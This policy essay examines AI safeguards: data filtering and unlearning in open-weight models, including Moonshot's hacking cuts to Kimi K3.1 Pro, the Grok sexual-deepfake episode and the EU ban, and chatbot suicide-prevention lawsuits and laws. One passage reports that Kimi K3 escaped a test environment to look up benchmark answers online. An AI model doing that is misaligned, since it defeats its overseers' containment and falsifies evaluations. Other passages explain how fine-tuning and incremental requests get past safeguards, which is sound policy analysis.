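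Unlearning and tamper-resistant training cost much less than a new pretraining run, but a modest amount of further training has often reversed their effects. Some newer methods withstand more retraining. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared ordinary unlearning with a version strengthened against relearning, in a biosecurity test on a 7-billion-parameter model. After retraining on 60 examples, the strengthened version scored 0.64 for forgetting and the ordinary one 0.37. Sixty examples is a small test, since a determined attacker could use many more.

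The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the open-model group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on filtered or unfiltered text. For the filter, they used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. They kept training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total, and used a small classifier to choose which of the rest to remove. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms.

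The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. That share should be even smaller for larger models, because the computation for filtering depends on the amount of text, while that for training also rises with the size of the model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on biology questions that stand in for weapons knowledge without being dangerous themselves. Choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46 percent of the time, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder test in which a model rated each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. Those results don't show whether a virologist would find the filtered models less useful.

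The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of risky biology text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles also left the filtered models ignorant of this material, although it quickly weakened the unlearning method that the researchers used for comparison. This matters because companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes.

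Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get. Their biology documents came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and an attacker would need material more dangerous than these, though nobody knows how much.

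Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the same kind of question. An AI agent with web search could find such passages itself. Adding unlearning to filtering stopped the models from using supplied passages, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. The weakness matters less for information that is easy to find, since a person could look it up without the model.

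Filtering does not reliably remove bad behaviour either. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, and they are sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that insulting someone takes no precise knowledge, whereas facts about a virus come from a small number of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

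### Larger models and stronger suppression

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weaker than other open models of their size, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for more capable ones. A very capable model might work out the missing facts from the remaining training data. Two studies from 2026 are encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same trend in models with up to 5 billion parameters. But Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 500 times as many as the largest model in either study.

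In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed medical text from the normal training data, then periodically interrupted training to reverse the usual adjustments on that subject, making the model worse at predicting medical text instead of better. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as one that had only been through filtering. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, though this trade-off improved as models grew.

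### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights the following month. During development, Moonshot had noticed that the model was getting much better at exploiting software flaws. The company traced this to security material in the training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks successfully. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed both before releasing the weights but kept general coding tasks.

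Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
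| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. This is weak protection, because an attacker can often try more than one target. If attempts succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker with two targets would break into at least one 96 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent without the cuts.

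Moonshot's stated aim was more limited. It did not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and it said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own figures, the cuts also made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking than DeepSeek's model, which it would otherwise have outperformed.

A later government test suggests how much ability remained. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent in a British and American study in July, while leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the new model performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three simulated computer networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before.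 The Institute had estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, and found in December that this gap had broadly held. Filters on closed models therefore give defenders a few months to prepare before similar abilities are available without filters.

The small effect of Moonshot's cuts doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training text from the start of pretraining. Moonshot made its cuts in the later stages of training, and its Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the model could keep whatever K3 had already learned. Hacking knowledge is also harder to separate from useful knowledge. Finding a software flaw takes much the same skill as fixing one, and a model that is excellent at programming will probably be good at both.

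### Why adoption is uneven

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all publicly mentioned filtering pretraining data by 2025. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of them gave precise details of what or how much they removed, or how they checked the result. For an open-weight model, this makes it hard to tell a thorough filter from a superficial one. Moonshot disclosed more by publishing results with and without its cuts.

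Some developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, are more specific about what they leave out. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, and ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins. Researchers had not yet tested how much fine-tuning would undo the filtering in such models.

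Filtering isn't universal partly because of timing, not because of computing costs. A company can adjust a classifier the day after launch, but it must choose a data filter before an expensive training run and may not discover a mistake until months later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions filtering errors and damage to data quality. However, Rathi and Radford found that a developer could add the missing material back fairly efficiently without starting again, though doing the same would still be quite expensive for an attacker.

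The same knowledge is useful to defenders and biologists. Moonshot argues that open models help teams check old software that rarely gets a security review. A hosted service can verify a scientist and loosen its filters for that person, but once a model is downloaded, its developer can't check whether the user is a vaccine researcher or an attacker. One experimental method trains a model so that the dangerous knowledge is stored in a small, removable group of parameters. The developer could then give trusted users the complete model and release a version without those parameters to everyone.

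A developer gains little from filtering well, because most of the damage from an attack falls on others. Its customers may notice only that the model is worse at security work or virology, and they can download a rival's model instead. Concern for its reputation can still give a developer a reason to filter. Moonshot had attracted scrutiny in August, when K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) also links the announcement to growing fears about AI-powered cyberattacks. These pressures may help explain why Moonshot made the cuts and publicised them, but they didn't lead it to remove most of the hacking ability.

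### How an outsider could check

A law requiring developers to filter dangerous documents out of their training data would be hard to enforce by inspecting the data. Developers rarely want to show it to outsiders, and the dangerous part may be tiny. If 20,000 documents in a collection of 400 million were dangerous, an inspector who read 10,000 chosen at random would have about a 61 percent chance of finding none of them. Software could scan the whole collection, but the inspector would still need proof that the company had trained its model on that collection and nothing else.

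Testing the model avoids this problem. A simple quiz isn't enough, because a model may refuse questions it could answer. The inspector could instead fine-tune the model on dangerous material and measure how quickly its answers improve. They should improve slowly if the model never learned the subject, and quickly if developers had only trained it to withhold what it learned. A law could then set a performance standard by requiring models to withstand a given amount of fine-tuning.

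Such a test would have to take place before release, since a fine afterwards would not recall copies already downloaded. The inspector would also need a secure collection of dangerous documents. A pass would show only that the model withstood that particular attack, and someone with better material or methods might still succeed.

For hacking, the developer would also have to show what its filter achieved. Anyone can test K3.1 Pro, but only Moonshot has the version trained without the filter, so outsiders can't confirm the 9.5-point difference. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison. A regulator could require that and check both versions itself, though training a second version adds to the cost. A limit on the released model's hacking score would be simpler to enforce, but it would also restrict tools that defenders use.

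### The open-source developers' case

Open-source developers have reasons besides cost to resist a duty to filter training data. François and colleagues, who included people from Mistral, Meta and Hugging Face, argue that openness can make AI safer because outsiders can examine a model and build their own protections. They see safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. On this view, a general-purpose model is like a hammer, which people can misuse even though it was not designed as a weapon, and a filtering rule would take useful knowledge away from everyone because of what a few people might do with it.

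They also point to computer security, where experts have argued for decades about publishing tools that both attackers and defenders can use. The US cybersecurity agency CISA describes a general consensus that defenders benefit more, partly because many attackers will get the tools anyway. This argument is strongest when defenders can act quickly, for instance by repairing a flaw before anyone exploits it. It is weaker for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than updating software. The argument that safety belongs to the whole system is also incomplete, since an attacker who runs a downloaded model controls the rest of the system too.

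Developers can filter training data and still share their work openly. O'Brien and colleagues publicly released their models and filtering code, withholding only the documents they had removed.

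## Sexual deepfakes: mature safeguards and an outright ban

Safeguards against sexual deepfakes need less new research than safeguards against dangerous knowledge in open-weight models. A sexual deepfake is a realistic AI-made picture, video or recording that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who wrote up the conclusions of the Singapore meeting, call the science of child safety and image-based abuse "comparatively mature". They think the field still lacks standardisation, adoption, and safeguards that people can't easily remove. In January 2026, users of the chatbot Grok made millions of sexualised pictures in nine days. By December, the EU had banned AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against the most explicit kinds of sexual deepfakes.

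### The available safeguards

Child-protection organisations keep lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A developer can compute the fingerprint of every picture in its training data and delete the matches without anyone looking at them. This misses images that nobody has reported yet, so developers also need classifiers to detect those. In December 2023, researchers found more than 1,000 images of child abuse in one large dataset for training AI. Even a model trained on clean data may be able to generate such images, because it can combine things it learned separately.

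A company that hosts its own image generator can check each request, check each picture before the user sees it, and refuse some edits to photographs of real people, such as removing clothes. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) found that users often reach a sexualised picture through a series of small edits, and therefore recommend safeguards that check the whole conversation.

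SafeGen, a 2024 research method, removes internal representations of explicit images from the model itself. This matters most for open-weight models, though further training may undo the removal.

Some companies had acted before 2026. Microsoft changed the model behind its image tool Designer in 2024, after sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. In 2025, Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned content showing real people.

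### Grok in January 2026

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which also owned the social network X. Users could reply to someone's photo on X and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly in the same thread. Fontana and colleagues point out that making and spreading a sexual deepfake used to take four steps (finding a tool, uploading a photo, generating the picture in private and publishing it elsewhere), whereas on X it took a single public request.

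Users had been getting Grok to undress women since at least May 2025. Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

The Times used two AI models on 525,000 of these images, one to find women and one to recognise sexual content, and checked some of the results by hand. It estimated that at least 41 percent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, classified a random sample of 20,000 images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center judged 12,995 of them sexualised,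 which implies about three million in total. The Center's figure is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither estimate shows how many of the pictures depicted a real person who had not consented.

The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few in the sample, chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but the Center's definition is broader than many legal ones.

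The Times's article links to an open-source image-recognition tool and to OpenAI's moderation service. If reporters could sort half a million pictures with existing tools, xAI could probably have checked each one before Grok posted it.

On 8 January, X let only paying users ask Grok's account for images. This greatly reduced the number of pictures, but anyone could still use X's separate editing button or Grok's own app and website. On 14 January, X said it would stop everyone from using Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the new limits did not cover the app or website. In March, xAI restricted image generation on the app and website to subscribers too. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents, which argues that charging for the feature made money without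 dealing with the risk.

The restrictions on X probably helped. Fontana and colleagues examined about 50,000 conversations from February and March in which Grok had produced an image, and about 3 percent led to a sexualised picture of a real person without consent. That is far below the January estimates, but Fontana and colleagues also used a narrower definition. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals. In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still on Grok's website, according to a Wired investigation described in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

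xAI did not answer the Times's questions. X said publicly that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that people who asked Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. This account puts most of the responsibility on users. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "Literally zero." AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, had already examined 800 items recovered from Grok's app and website, and judged that almost 10 percent showed realistic, very young-looking people in sexual activities.

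The people in the pictures bore most of the harm, while X may have gained from the traffic. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Musk's company SpaceX, which took over xAI in February, later estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million as it prepared to go public, Clubic reports.

### How governments responded

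Asian governments acted fastest. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. Malaysia restored access after X added safeguards, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove certain tools. All three blocks had ended by 1 February.

In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and the government said it would bring into force a law against creating such images. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January, the day X introduced its main restriction. Because so many governments acted within a week, it is hard to tell which influenced xAI most.

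Later action was slower. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop allowing sexual deepfakes. The city of Baltimore and three teenagers from Tennessee sued the company.

### What the EU ban requires

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on sexual deepfake tools. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Union's final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds two points to Article 5(1), the AI Act's list of forbidden practices. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's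 intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material.

Both points have applied since 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A company may not offer a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not offer one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces the material without significant technical modification, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this and correct misuse that comes to light. A general image generator can therefore avoid the ban by having good enough safeguards, so the ban indirectly requires such products to have them.

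The articles don't name any technique. A recital, an introductory passage that guides how courts read a law, lists options such as cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters and abuse detection. Lawyers have noticed the implied duty, and Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* advises providers of image, video and audio models to revisit their safeguards.

The table applies the wording to some invented products.

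| Product | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| App for undressing people in photos, with no check for consent | Yes |
| General image editor that undresses people on request and has no working filter | Yes |
| The same editor with up-to-date filters that users occasionally get past | Probably not, if the company corrects the weaknesses |
| Editor that puts adults in bikinis but never shows intimate parts | No |
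| Open-weight model that makes such images only after extensive retraining | Probably not |

The fourth row matters because many of the January pictures showed women in bikinis. The recital excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. In the spring data from Fontana and colleagues, 54 percent of the conversations that produced sexualised pictures involved changing someone into a sexualised outfit, and 42 percent involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, with some involving both. A company could therefore comply with point (ba) and still let users make many of the pictures that caused the scandal, although other laws might forbid them.

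### Who decides what is reasonable

The company first judges whether its system complies, because the ban doesn't require approval before launch. An authority can later disagree and impose a fine, which the company can challenge in court. National authorities supervise most systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those embedded in very large online platforms, so it would handle Grok on X.

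According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Copying a competitor's filter is not enough if it fails in the company's own product. But the European Union has set no numerical limit, and "reliably" can mean very different things on a large service. Grok made about 490,000 images a day at its January peak. If 1 percent of requests on a service that size sought forbidden images and the filter stopped 99 percent of them, about 49 a day would still get through, or nearly 18,000 a year.

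A common test would make the duty clearer for companies and easier to enforce. Without one, two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same filter. The standardisation that Bengio and colleagues call for would help, as long as the test also covered misuse spread over several requests.

### Laws that act on users and platforms

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. These rules apply after someone has made the image, and the Act doesn't require the company behind an image generator to install safeguards.

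Removal rules can help victims when platforms have a legal reason to comply. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers reported test images on X. In three weeks, X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual sexual content, but it quickly removed images reported for copyright infringement. US copyright law already gave platforms a strong reason to respond to copyright reports. But victims have to find an image before they can report it, and other people may have copied it by then.

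Laws against users have a different weakness, which is that the police have to identify each offender, whereas a safeguard in a popular product affects all its users at once. Fontana and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of three forums where people made sexual deepfakes, which found that a new US regulation had not reduced this activity. The EU ban also covers users, but only those who use a system to make the forbidden material.

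### Overblocking, open models and foreign websites

A filter can't detect whether the person in a photograph has consented. To avoid a large fine, a company may refuse every nude edit of a real person, including those that adults request of themselves. It may also block some art or medical pictures, although the recital allows for these. This overblocking probably does less harm than overblocking by biology filters, since few people need a general chatbot to undress someone in a photo. A filter that also blocked ordinary swimwear or breast-cancer advice would be harder to justify.

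Open-weight image models are a bigger gap. Fontana and colleagues cite research showing that Hugging Face and Civitai hosted many models for making non-consensual images. The ban may not cover a model's original developer if users have to modify the model significantly to make such images. People who adapt a model for this purpose and offer it to others are covered, but authorities have to find them.

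Safeguards in mainstream products are still useful despite these gaps. Other tools already existed in 2025, yet Grok's output rose fourteenfold within days once the trend took off on X. By comparison, one of the largest deepfake forums hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Many people will make sexual deepfake pictures when it takes one sentence on a site they already use, and some of them would not look for a special tool.

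Vergnolle also objects that Europe may need to enforce its existing rules instead of adding new ones. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks, and Vergnolle argues that it should have helped prevent the Grok episode. In December, Vergnolle still described the Commission's investigation as a test of that law. This is a strong argument for X, but the new ban also covers small websites that exist to undress people in images, which the Act's risk duties don't reach.

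Enforcement against such websites had barely begun when the ban took effect. Nine of the ten most popular were still available in the EU that afternoon, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had drawn over 38 million visits in October, including more than six million from the EU. Only one seemed to have gone offline, and it was subject to Estonian law. One day is too short to judge the ban, but operators outside the EU have less to fear from a European fine.

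The fine may also be small. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two maximums instead of the higher. For a website with annual turnover of €1 million, 7 percent is €70,000, which its owners might treat as a business expense. Authorities may achieve more through the large companies that send visitors to these sites and the app stores that carry similar tools. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing such tools from spreading.

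## Suicide safeguards in chatbots: lawsuits and a state law

Families who blame a chatbot for a relative's suicide have mostly sued under long-standing negligence and product liability law. A mother in Florida sued Character.AI in October 2024, and the parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI in August 2025. Both companies announced new safeguards around the time of the suits. New York and California now require some chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, but courts have not decided whether leaving out such a safeguard makes a chatbot defective.

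### The available safeguards

A developer can train the model to recognise a crisis, or run a separate classifier on the conversation, as Anthropic does for weapons. When either detects a risk, the product can show a crisis line number, pass the conversation to a more cautious model, end it, or alert a person.

Other safeguards depend on the user's age. Asking for a date of birth is easy, but a child can give a false one. Some companies therefore estimate age from how a person uses the product, and ask for a selfie or an identity document if an adult disputes the estimate. Alerts to parents work only when the parent's account is linked to the child's, and they can make things worse for a teenager whose problems are at home.

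Limits on long sessions can reduce both users' dependence on the chatbot and the risk that its safeguards fail. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at first but give a harmful answer many messages later.

False alarms limit how forcefully a product can respond. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of these users and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Out of a million users, it would flag 1,425 correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so seven flags in eight would be mistakes. That error rate is acceptable for showing a message about a crisis line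 but not for sending the police.

### How chatbots respond in tests

In a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, McBain and colleagues asked 13 clinical experts to rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, which gave 9,000 responses. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions with the highest risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those with the lowest. But the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the risk levels in the middle. Gemini was much less likely than the other two to directly answer any question, including harmless requests for statistics.

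Pichowicz and colleagues reported worse results the same year in *Scientific Reports*. They tested 29 chatbots, including mental-health apps, with messages from an imaginary user whose risk of suicide kept rising. None met all the criteria for an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard. The other 14 did not, often because they gave no emergency number or one for the wrong country.

Both studies used short scripts, whereas the lawsuits concern conversations that lasted weeks or months. The models have also changed since the studies. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 percent of difficult self-harm conversations, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose both the conversations and the standard, so the figures are better evidence that the model improved than that it is safe.

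### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people talk to invented or famous characters played by a language model. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of using it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that they had designed the characters to seem human and offered them to children without adequate protection. She said that the app never showed her son a message about a crisis line.

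In the week of the suit, the company announced such a message, triggered by certain phrases about self-harm, and a notice after an hour of use. It later added reports for parents. In November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with characters, a much larger commercial sacrifice than a pop-up message.

In court, Character.AI compared the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. In its motion to dismiss, quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. It also argued that product liability doesn't apply to a service or to ideas, and that Garcia had not identified a legal duty the company had broken.

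In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas that the characters expressed. She allowed Character.AI to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents families in these cases, overstates the order when it summarises it as deciding that the output is not protected speech.

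The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it had caused the death.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

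The family also alleges that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations automatically, because it already used the necessary technology to block requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If that is true, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it could not have intervened. However, refusing to print a song's lyrics is a simpler decision than cutting off a teenager who may have nobody else to talk to. In an amended complaint, the family added that OpenAI had loosened its rules on self-harm before Adam's death, partly by telling the model to keep such conversations going.

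OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it said that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, had broken its terms of use and had bypassed its safeguards. It added that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That figure supports OpenAI's claim that it had a working safeguard, but it also suggests that the system repeatedly detected the danger and never did more than refer him elsewhere.

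On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it wanted to improve. A month later it introduced parental controls, which can alert a parent if the company detects signs of acute distress. It began estimating users' ages in January 2026. OpenAI was already working on some of these measures before the suit, so the suit may have affected their timing more than their content.

The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined it with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported joining the cases, and Matthew Raine opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). On 1 December there were 33, and the litigation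 was still under way, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

### What a plaintiff has to prove

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm by that failure. American courts sometimes compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. In the earlier notation for a company's decision, a safeguard is roughly worth requiring if C + L < H, where L now stands for what users lose when the product becomes less useful. A court counts all of the harm, not only the company's share.

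Product liability concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The alternative has to be practical, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss sadness would probably not qualify, but one that stops encouraging a user after repeated signs of suicidal intent might.

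California is more favourable to plaintiffs. If the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In suitable cases, a plaintiff can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Neither California nor Florida requires proof of an alternative design, but plaintiffs in both states have good reason to offer one, because a jury can more easily find a design defective after seeing a better one.

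A published, affordable technique can thus become evidence that a product without it is defective. It can count even if most companies don't use it, since an American court held in the T.J. Hooper case in 1932 that a whole industry can be careless. But a paper may help with only some parts of a plaintiff's case.

| Issue | What a published technique can show | What the company may reply |
|---|---|---|
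| Was the danger foreseeable? | Researchers had reported the same failure before the death | They tested a different model |
| Was a safer design practical? | The safeguard worked in tests | It worked only in short, scripted conversations |
| Was the cost reasonable? | It added little computation | The paper ignored the harm from false alarms |
| Would it have prevented this death? | Users who saw it were more likely to seek help | This user had ignored similar messages |

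A company's own tools are usually better evidence than a paper. OpenAI offers other developers a free moderation service that detects text about self-harm, so it is difficult to call detection impractical. The monitoring records alleged in Raine would be even stronger evidence, because they concern the actual conversations.

If courts treated safeguards added after a death as an admission of fault, companies would have a reason to delay them. California therefore doesn't let plaintiffs use later safety measures to prove negligence, but its supreme court has allowed them as evidence in strict product-liability cases. Federal courts generally exclude them as proof of negligence or strict liability. OpenAI's parental controls could therefore be more useful as evidence to the Raines than Character.AI's changes would have been to Garcia.

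### Causation and free speech

Causation is often the hardest part of these lawsuits to prove. Suicide usually has several causes, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame one person for another's decision to die. The logs of a long conversation can provide detailed evidence of what a chatbot contributed, but not of what would have happened without it.

Statistics may show that a missing safeguard caused deaths among a chatbot's users without proving that it caused any particular death. Suppose the lack of a safeguard raises the number of suicides among users from 1,000 to 1,050 a year. With only these figures, each of the 1,050 families could show about a 5 percent chance that the safeguard would have saved their relative. Civil courts normally require proof that this was more likely than not, so every family would lose, even though the missing safeguard caused 50 of the deaths.

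The companies also deny that product law applies. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If a court accepted this argument, the strict-liability claims could fail, though negligence claims might survive.

Free speech is a serious objection to holding chatbot companies liable. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes the argument that creators shouldn't have to fear liability for harmful behaviour by a tiny fraction of their audience. A novel about suicide, for example, is legal even though it might affect a vulnerable reader. In the same article, the law professor Mary Anne Franks replies that speech isn't automatically protected, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to kill themselves. Unlike a novel, a chatbot responds to one person and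 can receive clear signs that the person is in danger. Legal claims about age checks, parental alerts or session limits avoid much of the free speech problem because they don't depend on what the chatbot may say.

Another defence is Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. It fits chatbots poorly, because the company's own model writes the answers. It has also become a weaker defence against claims about design. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reported in November 2025 that a California judge had refused to let Section 230 block claims that social media platforms harm young users.

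### California's SB 243

California's legislature passed SB 243 without waiting for the courts. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers "companion chatbots", AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts customer-service bots and some others with a narrow purpose. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but it probably falls within the definition because it can sustain a relationship and many people use it for company.

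An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service when they express such thoughts, and the operator must publish details of it on its website. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

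SB 243 is mainly a management-based rule, because each company writes its own protocol, but the crisis referral is prescriptive. The law does not require companies to alert parents, end dangerous conversations or meet a minimum detection rate. A company's duties towards minors apply only to users it knows are minors, so it has little reason to find out which users are.

From July 2027, the law requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and on how many crisis referrals they made. They must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law doesn't define these methods or require evidence that the safeguard itself works. A company might adapt a clinical questionnaire that researchers have validated in interviews, but it may not work on a chat log. The number of referrals is also hard to interpret, because a rise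 could mean that the company is detecting more people in danger or that it has more false alarms.

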